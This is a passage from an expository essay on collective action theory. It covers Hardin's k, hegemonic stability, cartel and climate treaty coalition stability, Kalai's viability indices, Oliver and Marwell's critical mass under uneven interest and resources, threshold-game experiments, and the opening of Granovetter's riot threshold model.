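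The remedy fails when an actor's effect on others is out of proportion to its interest in the good. Suppose A still values the good at 8 but can raise only 3. A and B have a combined interest of 13 units, which should be enough. But B will contribute less than 5, so together they cannot raise even 8. The minimal coalitions are now ABC, BCD and ABDE, and k has risen from 2 to 3, although nobody's interest has changed. Similarly, in climate negotiations, a small island state would be a large actor by interest but a tiny one by contribution, so no single weight describes it.

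### Does world order need a dominant state?

The political theorist Russell Hardin used k to restate Olson's theory in his 1982 book *Collective Action*. Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of student notes on the book, quotes his definition of k as the size of any subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" without help from the rest. A group is privileged if k is 1 and latent if k is greater than 1, because the subgroup's members then face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. Hardin calls a group intermediate if k is only slightly above 1.

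Olson distinguished intermediate from latent groups by whether members notice each other's contributions. Hardin's version depends only on k, so a group's total size matters only if it changes k. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar test to define a collective good. Cleaner air is a collective good for a group if all its members, or some subgroup, would prefer that each of them paid a little more for a less polluting car. But Hardin's definition refers to "any" subgroup, and in an unequal group these subgroups can differ in size, as AB and BCD do, so a k of 2 describes only the smallest.

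In the 1970s, scholars of international relations applied the idea of a privileged group to the world economy. Trade had been unusually open when Britain dominated in the late nineteenth century, and again when the United States did in the mid-twentieth. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that international economic stability was a collective good, and that states would provide too little of it unless one of them was dominant. This view became known as hegemonic stability theory, a "hegemon" being a dominant state. Under this theory, in Hardin's terms, the world economy is stable only when k is 1.

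Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that hegemonic stability theory must assume that states cannot act collectively. If two or three large states would gain by keeping markets open together, markets need not close when the hegemon declines. Contrary to the theory, Snidal concluded from simple formal models that states as a whole may be better off after a hegemon declines than at the height of its power, and that the benefits may be better distributed.

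Olson's point that a privileged group usually gets too little of a good helps explain how this could happen. In the earlier example with units costing 10 each, the member with 60 percent of the benefit bought the first unit, worth 20 to the group, but not the second, worth 16. If that member is a hegemon among five states, the group's net gain is 10. Suppose the hegemon declines and the five shares become 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent. No state will buy a unit alone. But the two largest together receive 65 percent of the benefit, so the first unit is worth 13 to them and the second 10.4. If they act together, they will buy both, and the group's net gain rises to 16. If they cannot agree on how to divide the cost, the group may get nothing.

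Other critics questioned whether a hegemon would want free trade at all. A country that buys a large part of the world's exports can use a tariff to push down the prices it pays, so it may gain by restricting trade. Free trade also may not be a collective good, because a country can keep its tariffs high against those that refuse to lower theirs. Gowa (1989) replied in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that the critics had overstated their case. She argued that hegemonic stability theory reflects real barriers to free trade, including that each state's best policy depends on what the others do and that states have different information. Two or three states that would gain by cooperating still have to overcome these barriers.

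It is hard to tell whether a hegemon gains by acting alone, as the estimates Gowa cites for Britain show. One economic historian calculated that Britain lost at most 4 percent of its national income by choosing free trade over the tariff that would have served it best. A later estimate of the loss was about 0.5 percent in the very short run and much less over a longer period. If free trade in Britain also led other countries to lower their tariffs, an assumption used in one of the later study's calculations, Britain gained. Whether k was 1 therefore depends partly on how other countries responded.

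Gowa thought the theory's most serious flaw was that it neglected the politics of trade between states with no government above them. Such states may care about their relative power as well as their own gains. She noted that an agreement could in theory make every state richer without changing the balance of power, but only if the states knew how much each valued the possible outcomes and agreed on a common scale for measuring their gains. She thought this unlikely in practice. Relative power is an especially serious concern for a coalition that provides a collective good, because outsiders gain without paying. If A and B pay for the good that costs 10, C gains 4, while A gains less than 3. If C is A's rival, A may prefer that nobody has the good.

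## Why a coalition worth forming may not hold

Members may leave a coalition even if it makes all of them better off. Schelling's k is the size of the smallest coalition whose members do better than if nobody cooperated. But a member deciding whether to stay compares what it gets by staying with what it would get by leaving, which depends on how the remaining members would respond.

### Internal and external stability

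d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, worked out this comparison for a cartel. In their model, some of the identical firms in an industry restrict their output and set the price. The firms outside the cartel sell as much as they profitably can at that price. All the firms earn more than they would under full competition, but the outsiders earn the most, since they get the higher price without holding back. The economist George Stigler had remarked in 1950 that someone promoting a merger could expect encouragement from every firm, but not participation.

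A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability). A member of a cartel of four should therefore compare its profit with what an outsider earns when the cartel has three members. Leaving would let the firm produce more but would also lower the price, so its profit could fall.

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a finite number of identical firms can always form a stable cartel. Start with a cartel of one and add firms for as long as the next one gains by joining. The process stops when no outsider wants to join or when every firm is a member. The last firm to join gained by doing so, and the firms are identical, so no member gains by leaving. The proof fails if each firm is so small that its departure has no effect on the price. Leaving then always pays, and no cartel is stable.

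A stable cartel may achieve little. In the paper's numerical example, the only stable cartel in any industry with at least four firms has three members. With ten firms, the example's formulas imply that this cartel raises the price by 2.3 percent, whereas a cartel of all ten would raise it by a third.

### Ten equal actors

The same two conditions apply to any collective good. Suppose there are ten actors, and each contribution costs the contributor 2.5 and gives 1 to each of the ten, including the contributor. Coalition members contribute if doing so makes them better off than if none of them did, and outsiders never contribute.

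| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who left would get | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 | 75 |

Two members would each lose 0.5 by contributing, so k is 3. If one of three members leaves, the other two stop contributing and the leaver gets nothing. Each of the three therefore stays, although each of the seven outsiders gets six times as much. If one of four members leaves, the other three still gain by contributing, so they continue, and the leaver gets 3 instead of 1.5. For the same reason, no outsider wants to become the fourth member. A coalition of exactly three is the only stable one that provides any of the good. The ten actors may also remain without the good, because nobody gains by contributing alone.

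The stable coalition achieves 30 percent of what full cooperation would. In a group of 100 with the same costs and benefits, the stable coalition would still have three contributors, but it would achieve only 3 percent. In a group of five, it would achieve 60 percent.

Larger coalitions can be stable when there is less to gain. If each contribution cost 7.5, a coalition of eight of the ten actors would be stable and would achieve 80 percent of the possible gain. But full cooperation would then be worth only 25 to the group, rather than 75.

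### Why treaties are often larger than the models predict

States can leave treaties, and no government above them can make them stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models to study treaties that hold without outside enforcement. In one, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of non-signatories depend on each other, and the other is a repeated game. In both, Barrett found that when many countries share the resource, a treaty can do little to improve on what would happen if they didn't cooperate.

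Three is also the largest coalition that holds in a common model of climate treaties, which Harstad (2024) uses in *On International Cooperation* to explain this limit. Countries choose how far to cut emissions beyond what they would do for their own sake, and deeper cuts cost increasingly more. Members of a larger coalition make deeper cuts because they count the benefit to more partners. If one leaves, the others continue but cut less. In convenient units, each of three members gains 2 by staying and would also gain 2 by leaving. Each of four members gains 4.5 by staying but would gain 6 by leaving. Changing the cost of cuts or the harm from emissions doesn't affect the limit, because it changes the gains from staying and leaving in the same proportion.

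Many real treaties have far more members than this kind of theory can explain. Osmani and Tol give the example of the Montreal Protocol on CFCs. Climate agreements have a mixed record. As Harstad recounts, only 37 countries had binding cuts under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and one of them, Canada, withdrew in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each sets its own pledge, which is not legally binding.

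Coalitions in the models are small partly because a country that leaves expects all the others to stay. If instead members can leave but not return, and each foresees who will leave next, a coalition of six is stable in the ten-actor example. If one member left, two more would follow, leaving three, and the first to leave would get 3 instead of 3.5. By the same reasoning, a coalition of nine is also stable, but one of ten is not.

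The models also usually allow only one coalition. If the ten actors formed three separate coalitions of three, nine would contribute and get 6.5 each. A member that left would end its own coalition and get 6. Harstad points out that countries form many coalitions side by side, including in trade and environmental policy.

Whether a coalition holds also depends on the production function. In *Stable Partial Cooperation in Managing Systems with Tipping Points*, Wagener and de Zeeuw (2021) studied users of a lake that deteriorates abruptly once pollution passes a certain level. The risk of sudden loss makes leaving less attractive, so the stable coalition is larger than it would be without a tipping point. Where a coalition large enough to protect the lake would be unstable, they found that the damage from tipping was small. A stable coalition to restore a lake that had already tipped was generally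 harder to form, even when restoration was physically possible.

### Unequal actors and side payments

When actors are unequal, whether a coalition holds depends on which actors belong to it and whether they can pay each other. Harstad's survey of the treaty literature reports that differences in what countries want often make the stable coalition smaller. Payments between countries can make it larger, and may be necessary if the countries are very unequal. But in one of the models he cites, such payments increase emissions.

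A variation on the ten-actor example shows how payments can both help and harm. Suppose one actor, A, gets 2 from every contribution, while the others still get 1. If A and B both contribute, A gains 1.5 and B loses 0.5. They can form a coalition if A pays B more than 0.5.

If side payments are impossible, A and B need a third member, C. A gains 3.5, while B and C gain 0.5 each. This coalition is stable because all contributions would stop if B left, since C would lose by continuing with A. If A can pay its partners, however, B can leave and expect A to pay C to continue. B would then get 2 without contributing, so A has to pay B at least 1.5 to stay. C can demand the same. If A pays both, it keeps at most 0.5, and with only one partner it could gain at most 1. A, which has the most to gain, may therefore be better off if everyone knows that it cannot pay.

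### When the same actors meet again

When actors face the same choice repeatedly, a large coalition can be easier to hold together than a small one because its members have more to lose. Suppose all ten actors contribute in every round, and if anyone fails to, nobody ever contributes again. A defector gets 9 instead of 7.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so contributing is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one in six. If only three actors contribute, a defector gets 2 instead of 0.5, and the chance of another round has to be at least three in four.

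In the one-round model, the other members decide whether to contribute after learning that an actor has left. In the repeated game, they discover a defection only after it has happened, so the defector gains for a round. The sooner and more reliably they notice, the deeper the cooperation they can sustain, which favours small groups.

The members also have to be willing to punish a defector. If one of the ten defects, the other nine could still get 6.5 each by carrying on without it, so their threat to stop may not be credible. Barrett's second model therefore allows only punishments that the members would not later agree to abandon.

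Whether a threat to punish is credible also depends on how power is distributed. In the model in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008), no state gains by contributing alone. The largest state chooses its partners and demands the same effort from each. If a partner falls short, all contributions stop for a set number of rounds. A small state's effort is as burdensome as a large state's but produces little, so small states are the first to drop out when the demand rises. The leading state may also prefer to continue without a small partner rather than stop all contributions to punish it, and a partner that foresees this will free ride.

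Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of distributions of state sizes. As the leading state grew, it tended to demand more effort from each member of a smaller coalition. In worlds with many small states, the effort demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86 on the model's scale, while the coalition's share of the other states' combined size fell from 44 to 32 percent. In worlds with fewer and larger states, that share fell only from 62 to 54 percent. These results depend on the leading state demanding similar effort from all its partners. If it could set a separate quota for each state, it would do best to include every state.

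### How many firms are few?

In 1973, the economist Reinhard Selten concluded from a theoretical model that "four are few and six are many", meaning that he expected firms to collude in a market of four but rarely in a market of six. In laboratory experiments on this question, participants usually play firms that choose their output over many rounds, and the price falls as total output rises. Tacit collusion occurs if they restrict output without making an agreement.

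Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion between two firms, while three firms tended to produce the Nash equilibrium output and markets with four or five were never collusive. In a later meta-analysis and two experiments with 368 participants, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether the firms were equal or unequal. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that the European Commission, in its merger cases, appeared to expect tacit collusion only between two firms of fairly similar size.

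Extra firms can reduce cooperation by increasing the reward for defecting or by making it riskier to rely on everyone else, as in a stag hunt with a larger party. Martinez Martinez and Normann designed an experiment to isolate the added risk by varying group size without making cooperation harder to sustain in equilibrium.

*Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that letting firms talk to each other raised profits regardless of the number of firms, and that medium-sized groups gained the most.

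The benefit of watching each other depends on what the actors see. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2025) combined 71 studies of contributions to a collective good with 18 studies of oligopoly. Showing everyone what the others earned reduced contributions, and the effects of information were similar in the oligopoly experiments. A free rider usually earns more than those who contribute, so people who copy the highest earner will stop contributing. Actors may partly overcome this with time. In some experiments, groups of two or three firms competed fiercely for the first 25 to 50 rounds but slowly became more collusive over 1,200 rounds.

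### How many loyal players are enough?

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by defecting alone, but players may still worry that others will defect. Kalai (2018) proposed two indices in *Viable Nash Equilibria* to measure how much this matters. The formation index, F, is the smallest number such that if any group of that many players commits to the equilibrium, each remaining player does best by following, whatever the other remaining players do. The defection index, D, is the largest number of potential defectors that the equilibrium can deter, meaning that each does best by staying loyal, whatever the other potential defectors do. In a game with n players, F and D add up to n.

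Suppose 200 million people can each pay $9.99 to join a communication network, and each subscriber gets a benefit of $1 for every other subscriber. Once any ten people have joined, everyone else should too, so F is 10 and D is 199,999,990. Now suppose the police are questioning 36 partners in a crime. If nobody confesses, all go free. If anyone does, those who confess get three years in prison and the others get ten. Silence is an equilibrium, but a suspect who expects even one other to confess should confess too, so D is only 1 and F is 35.

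These indices depend only on how the payoffs rank, not on their size. If confessing shortened the sentence by an hour instead of seven years, D would still be 1, though the suspects would be much more likely to stay silent. In the ten-actor example, full cooperation has a D of 0 when the game is played once, because each actor gains 1.5 by defecting alone.

The indices also give the number of players without identifying them. *Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai 2023) gives the example of one chip producer and many customers who all need to match the type of chip it makes. If the producer switches to another type, every customer has a reason to follow, but nobody has a reason to follow a single customer who switches. D is 1 because one defector can undo the equilibrium, but that defector has to be the producer.

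For unequal actors, F can therefore be higher than the number of commitments needed. In another of Kalai's examples, three Democrats and five Republicans each choose one of two options, and each wants to differ from as many members of the other party as possible. F is 6 for the equilibrium in which the parties choose opposite options. But it is enough for the three Democrats to commit to one option, because every Republican will then choose the other. If the players move in turn, two Democrats are enough, because their commitment gives all five Republicans a reason to choose the opposite option, which then gives the third Democrat a reason to join the first two.

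## Oliver and Marwell's critical mass with uneven interest and resources

In most of the models so far, an actor either cooperates or doesn't. But firms and states can usually choose how much to give, and the first million dollars may achieve far more or far less than the tenth. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, analyzed how this affects a group whose members differ in both their interest in a collective good and the resources they can contribute.

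Physicists use "critical mass" for the amount of radioactive material a nuclear explosion requires, and activists had borrowed the term for the number of people a movement needs before it takes off. Oliver and colleagues used it for the small part of a group that makes large contributions while the majority give little or nothing. Sometimes these few provide the good for everyone, as when a few willing plaintiffs and the lawyers of the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, won the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. But a bus boycott like the one in Montgomery needs mass participation, so a few people can at most contribute what it takes to get it started.

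The critical mass's role depends on the production function, which relates total contributions to the amount of the good or the probability of getting it.

### Saving a school

Oliver and colleagues imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes where the city plans to close the school. Closure would cut the value of each home by an average of $20,000, for a total loss of $20 million. If the owners spend nothing, the school will certainly close. If they spend $100,000 on a lawyer to take the case to court, the school will certainly stay open. Spending less gives them some chance of success.

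The owners decide one at a time. Each knows the production function and how much the others have already given, and wants the highest expected gain. Write V for an owner's interest, c for the cost of contributing one unit, and P(x) for the probability of success when contributions total x. An owner who gives r when the others have already given g gains

V × [P(g + r) − P(g)] − c × r

The first part is the owner's interest multiplied by the increase in the chance of success, and the second is the cost of the gift. An owner gains by giving one more unit if that unit raises the chance of success by more than c/V. This increase is the slope of the production function. Here a unit is one dollar, so c is 1. An owner with $20,000 at stake will give another dollar only if it raises the chance of success by more than one in 20,000.

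Suppose first that the production function is linear, so that every dollar adds the same amount, one in 100,000. That amount is worth $200 to the neighbourhood as a whole but only 20 cents to an ordinary owner, who therefore gives nothing.

Now suppose a developer is about to sell 50 of the homes and stands to lose $1 million. Each dollar contributed is worth $10 to the developer, who pays the full $100,000 and is $900,000 better off. The other 950 owners pay nothing. This is one of Olson's privileged groups. With a linear function, his test alone determines whether an owner contributes. An owner with more than $100,000 at stake will pay the whole bill if they have the money, and anyone with less at stake will give nothing. What others have already given makes no difference, because each dollar adds the same benefit.

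Oliver and colleagues thought linear functions were uncommon in collective action. With a curved function, an actor may be willing to provide part of a good but not all of it, or all of it but not just part.

### When each contribution adds less than the last

A production function is decelerating if each unit contributed adds less than the one before. In a middle-class district, the first person to call city hall about a pothole might raise the chance of a repair to 40 percent. The second call raises it to 70 percent, the third to 80, and the sixth to only 90.

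The school board might be similarly responsive if it feared losing loyal supporters. In one of the paper's examples, the first $10,000 makes the chance of saving the school 90 percent, and the next $10,000 raises it only to 92. Each dollar an ordinary owner gives is now worth $1.80 to that owner in the first stretch and 4 cents in the second. If each owner can give $2,000, the first five to decide will each give that amount and gain $1,600 by doing so. Contributions then stop because no ordinary owner has a reason to go on, although making the school's survival certain would cost another $90,000 and be worth $2 million to the neighbourhood.

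Here 1,000 owners would each gain by giving when nobody else has, and the first stretch needs only five of them. Oliver and colleagues called this a surplus. In theory the owners might all wait for one another, as can happen in a privileged group when several members would each pay alone. Oliver and colleagues expected that somebody usually would pay, because a wasted contribution is a small loss compared with the good's value, and that it would probably be whoever wanted the good most. They cited an earlier study by Oliver in which active members of neighbourhood organizations were less likely than token members to believe that their neighbours would act if a problem arose.

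When resources are scarcer, the order in which members give affects the total. Suppose A, B and C can give 10 each towards a good that is worth 60 to A, 40 to B and 25 to C. The first 10 raises the chance of getting the good from zero to 50 percent, the second to 80 percent, and the third to 100 percent. An actor gains by giving the first 10 only if the good is worth more than 20 to them, the second only if it is worth more than 33, and the third only if it is worth more than 50.

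If C gives first, B second and A third, each gains by giving and the good is certain. But if A gives first and B second, C would have to pay 10 for an increase worth 5, so the group stops at 80 percent. A has spent its money on an increase that C would have paid for, and no one left will pay for the last one.

In the paper's simulations, total contributions were as much as 20 to 30 percent lower when the most interested members gave first than when they gave last. This happened when the group had roughly the amount of resources it needed. Unfortunately, the most interested members are the most likely to go first. Fundraisers sometimes avoid this by having a highly interested donor promise to match smaller gifts, so that the others have to give before the donor does.

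### When each contribution adds more than the last

In a poor district with little political influence, 20 calls about a pothole might raise the chance of a repair to only 1 percent. Another 20 might raise it to 10 percent, and 20 more might worry city officials enough to raise it to 90 percent. This production function is accelerating because each set of 20 calls adds more than the one before.

If the school board paid little attention to the neighbourhood, the lawyer's early work might achieve almost nothing. In another of the paper's examples, the first $10,000 raises the chance of success by 1.56 percentage points. An owner would need more than $641,026 at stake to gain by giving that sum alone, so nothing happens in a neighbourhood where everyone has $20,000 at stake.

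Once someone has covered the start-up cost, however, each later gift achieves more, so people with less at stake can gain by giving. Suppose the three steps in the example with A, B and C are reversed, so that the first 10 adds 20 percentage points, the second 30 and the third 50. Only someone with an interest of more than 50 now gains by going first, and A has an interest of 60. B then gains by giving the second 10 and C by giving the third, so the good is certain. If A's interest were 45, nobody would start, and the three would go without a good that costs 30 and is worth 110 to them together.

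Economists often assume an S-shaped function, which accelerates at first and decelerates later. The most interested contribute during the flat start, and the less interested join on the steep part. When the curve flattens again, the less interested stop, and those who might have continued have already used up their resources. The group therefore tends to get less than the full amount.

### Uneven interest and uneven resources

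The table shows the probability that A, B and C reach with each kind of function. Each actor considers only the immediate effect of its own contribution, and the most interested actor contributes first if it gains by doing so.

| Interests of A, B and C | Resources of A, B and C | Decelerating function | Accelerating function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 42, 41 | 10, 10, 10 | 80% | 0% |
| 60, 40, 25 | 10, 10, 10 | 80% | 100% |
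| 45, 40, 25 | 10, 10, 10 | 80% | 0% |
| 45, 40, 25 | 20, 10, 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 45, 40, 25 | 0, 10, 20 | 50% | 0% |

The first two groups have the same total interest. With an accelerating function, the group with equal interest gets nothing because nobody values the good enough to start contributing. Uneven interest can also decide the outcome with a decelerating function, because one actor can value the good enough to contribute even when the average interest is too low, as in Olson's privileged groups.

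The last three groups have the same interests and the same total resources. With an accelerating function, moving 10 from C to A turns failure into complete success, because A can now contribute enough for the first two steps at once. Together they bring A a benefit of 22.5 for a contribution of 20, although the first alone would be a loss. With a decelerating function, the first unit contributed achieves the most, so an actor doesn't need enough resources to reach a steeper part later. In the 1985 simulations, distributing resources unevenly around the same average didn't change the average total contribution to decelerating goods, but it made results less predictable.

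Large resources can make up for a smaller interest. With the school board that responds slowly, an owner with $150,000 at stake and $100,000 to spend gains $50,000 by paying for everything, while an owner with $600,000 at stake but only $10,000 to spend would lose $640 by contributing all of it.

In the last row, the actor with the most resources cares least about the good. A wants it most but has nothing to give, while C has 20 but cannot gain by starting. The damage is smaller with a decelerating function, but B provides the first step and C refuses to provide the second. A positive correlation between interest and resources helps in both cases. In the simulations of decelerating goods, a group with a perfect correlation contributed two to three times as much as the same group with equal resources.

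These results assume that actors can give part of what they have. Oliver and Marwell pointed out in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001) that many later models required members to give everything or nothing. Uneven resources often reduce contributions in such models, because a rich member with a moderate interest would give a little but gives nothing when the only alternative is to give everything. Oliver and Marwell thought partial giving was the more common situation. Schelling's example of treaty ratification is an exception.

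### Actors who look ahead and bargain

A large firm would usually consider how its competitors will respond. If A's interest is 45 and the function is accelerating, A loses 1 by giving the first 10 and stopping there. But A can see that B would then gain by giving, and C after that, so A would end up with a good worth 45 after giving only 10.

Oliver and colleagues called this indirect production. Their example is a homeowner named Jones, who has $30,000 at stake and $10,000 to give. His gift alone is worth only $468 to him in expectation, but if it leads others to give the remaining $90,000, he comes out $20,000 ahead. They doubted that anyone could trace such a chain through 1,000 homeowners. Three actors could do so with a few lines of arithmetic, if each knows what the good is worth to the others. An important objection to the simple decision rule is therefore strongest in small groups.

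Looking ahead helps with an accelerating function because nobody saves anything by waiting. B and C will want to pay once the others have, so the only obstacle is doubt about whether they will follow, as in a stag hunt. An "all or none" contract can remove that doubt. Each party promises a set amount, and everyone gets their money back if anyone fails to pay. With a contract for the full $100,000, a homeowner whose share is $10,000 gains by signing if they have more than $10,000 at stake, instead of more than $641,026. With a contract for $80,000, which would buy a 56 percent chance in the same example, they need more than $17,857 at stake.

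With a decelerating function, agreement is harder when actors look ahead. In the original example, where A's interest is 60, C knows that A and B will provide an 80 percent chance of the good even if C contributes nothing. C gets 20 if it refuses to contribute and 15 if it contributes first and the others complete the good. A gets 38 if it contributes first and 50 if C does. C therefore has a reason to hold out, and both have a reason to understate their interest.

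The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn later connected these cases to standard games. As Oliver and Marwell summarize his work, accelerating functions produce assurance games (stag hunts), and decelerating functions produce games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both suffer if neither does. The prisoner's dilemma covers only a fairly small share of the possible cases. Collective action can therefore fail through hard bargaining even when every actor would rather contribute than go without the good.

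Oliver and colleagues doubted that manoeuvres such as holding out were common in social and political life. Most of their examples came from neighbourhoods and voluntary groups, where the stakes are modest and people often take turns. A small group of firms or governments, with lawyers and years to negotiate, has more to gain from holding out.

### Six players and a fixed target

Experiments with small groups offer a partial test. In a game that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008, six players started with €40 each and put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. They kept their remaining money if the account reached €120. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90 percent, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort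 distribution in climate change mitigation*.

A fixed target is an extreme kind of accelerating function, because contributions produce no benefit until the total reaches the target. The 1985 model implies that a group of equal players should either give nothing or keep contributing until they reach it. Yet *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most of Milinski's groups fell just short. That is the worst result, because the players have paid and may still lose what they have left. Real players evidently start contributing without knowing whether the others will give enough to reach the target.

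Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) made the players unequal in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. They divided 240 students into 40 groups of six and set the risk of loss at 50 percent. A computer chose the contributions for the first three rounds. It took €2 a round from everyone in half of the groups. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, who entered the fourth round with €40 while the players who had contributed had €28. Each group's account then held €36, so the players had to contribute another €84 in seven rounds.

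Only two of the ten unequal groups reached the target, compared with five of the ten equal ones. The rich players had more to give and also more to lose, because failure put at risk whatever they still held. By the logic of the 1985 model, this match between resources and interest should have helped the unequal groups. But ten groups of each kind is a small sample, and if inequality had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in six.

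The rich also could not gain by providing the good on their own. Three rich players who gave €4 in every round would have reached the target exactly, but each would have kept €12, less than the €20 each could expect if nobody gave anything. With or without inequality, no five players could pay the remaining €84 and all expect to gain, so the smallest coalition that gained was the whole group, and k was 6. The experiment can show whether large actors get others to contribute, but not whether they will pay for everyone.

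The evidence supports the critical mass account on that narrower point. Rich players in the successful unequal groups gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled and €9.83 over the first three, compared with €2.06 and €6.67 in the groups that failed. Poor players did not make up the difference when rich players gave less. But the comparison can't establish how much the rich players' example influenced others, because Tavoni and colleagues did not assign generous players to some groups and ungenerous ones to others, and early contributions bring the target closer even if they don't lead anyone else to give more.

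Equal shares would also have left the poor half of the group no better off, since a poor player who gave €2 a round would have finished with €14, the same as the average result of giving nothing. A rich player would have finished with €26, compared with an average of €20 from giving nothing, so the rich could afford to pay more and let the poor pay less. When Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should contribute more, 90 percent of the poor and 62 percent of the rich agreed.

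In two further sets of groups, players could twice announce how much they planned to give. These pledges were not binding, but seven of the ten equal groups and six of the ten unequal ones reached the target. Players mostly kept their pledges, and groups that kept them closely were more likely to succeed. A small group may therefore be able to get past the flat part of the function with something weaker than an all-or-none contract.

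Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small does not always occur in later versions of the threshold game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players between €20 and €60 to start with and found that they shared the effort unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that the poor contributed disproportionately.

In the largest recent test, *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) directly compared two production functions. They ran 16 versions of a repeated game with more than 1,600 participants in groups of two or four, varying how much each player could spend and how productive each player's contributions were. A more productive player gets more of the good for each unit contributed, which lowers c/V just as a higher interest would.

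With a linear function, groups gained the most when the richer players were also the more productive, which fits the claim that it helps when the same actors have both advantages. But the reason differs from the one in the 1985 model. Each player lost by contributing in a single round, so the model predicts that nobody would give anything. Pairs gave about 55 to 70 percent of their money because they met for at least 20 rounds and tended to match what their partner had just done.

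With a fixed target, uneven resources reduced the groups' gains even when the richer players were more productive. Pairs with unequal endowments did particularly badly in the early rounds, and groups of four did badly throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to disagreement about fair shares. A player with 36 coins may think everyone should give the same amount, while a partner with 12 may think everyone should give the same proportion. Players with equal endowments don't face this problem because both rules require the same contribution. The simulations of the 1980s didn't include such disagreements because their actors cared only about their own gains.

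The players in all these games knew where the target was. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which groups were almost certain to avoid a dangerous threshold when they knew its location, but cooperation collapsed when they did not. This may be because uncertainty changes the shape of the production function. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each unit contributed in that range raises the chance of success by one percentage point, so the function there is a straight line instead of a step. An actor for whom one point is worth less than a unit costs will give nothing, like the ordinary homeowner in the linear case.

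*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also tested five language models in the six-player game. Most gave close to an equal share whatever the risk, which left groups with no margin if one player stopped contributing in the last round.

### What Oliver and Marwell later defended

By 2001, Oliver and Marwell had found 223 citations of their work on the critical mass. About two thirds were passing mentions, and many of the others described the critical mass as a threshold, the number of people needed to tip a group into full participation. Oliver and Marwell objected that this describes only the accelerating case. With a decelerating function, the first contributors provide some of the good, which gives everyone else a reason not to contribute.

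Oliver and Marwell stood by the distinction between the two cases and the claim that a small group is often at the core of collective action, but they conceded that the detailed models lacked empirical support. They had found little evidence that groups solve the accelerating case with explicit contracts. People seemed more often to signal their intentions or to act in the hope that others would follow, which is consistent with the effect of non-binding pledges in Tavoni's experiment. Oliver and Marwell also thought that models in which people act with some probability fit behaviour better than their own fixed decision rules did.

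The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who studied the Leipzig protests that preceded the end of East Germany, posed a more direct challenge. She argued that protest grew faster when moderates joined early, because people learned from each protest how widespread discontent was, and someone who always protests reveals little about anyone else. If the same holds among a few firms, the keenest firm may influence the others least, even if it contributes the most.

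### Resources that cannot replace one another

All of these models add contributions together, so a dollar from one homeowner counts the same as a dollar from another. *Collective Action, Networks, and Critical Mass for Market Formation* (Struben and Lee, 2018) examines projects that need different things from different actors. It finds that uneven resources, which usually make collective action easier in critical mass theory, make it harder when one resource is a poor substitute for another.

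Suppose a payment system needs both banks and phone companies, and its level equals the smaller of their two contributions. If each side can contribute 20, the system reaches a level of 20. If the banks can contribute 30 and the phone companies 10, the total is still 40, but the system reaches only 10, and another 20 from the banks would not raise it.

Struben, Lee and Bingham (2020), in *Collective Action Problems and Resource Allocation During Market Formation*, cite the failure of a global market for mobile payments. The technology was ready and consumers had shown interest, but the main companies disagreed about what shared infrastructure to build and held back their resources. In the paper's simulations, trying to anticipate others could make the problem worse when firms were linked to others with the same role in the market. For instance, a bank that watches only other banks may learn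 that they are ready to contribute, but not whether any phone company is.

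## Why mass tipping models transfer poorly to a handful of actors

Many readers confused Oliver and Marwell's critical mass with tipping points, which have their own models. Whether a percentage from those models is meaningful for an industry or a few powerful states depends on how the models derive it.

### One threshold in a crowd of 100

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in a third, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins and the riot ends there. Granovetter remarked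 that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and a share r of the crowd is rioting at one moment, then the share rioting at the next moment is F(r). The riot stops growing when F(r) equals r. In the altered crowd, one person is rioting and exactly one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so no one else joins.

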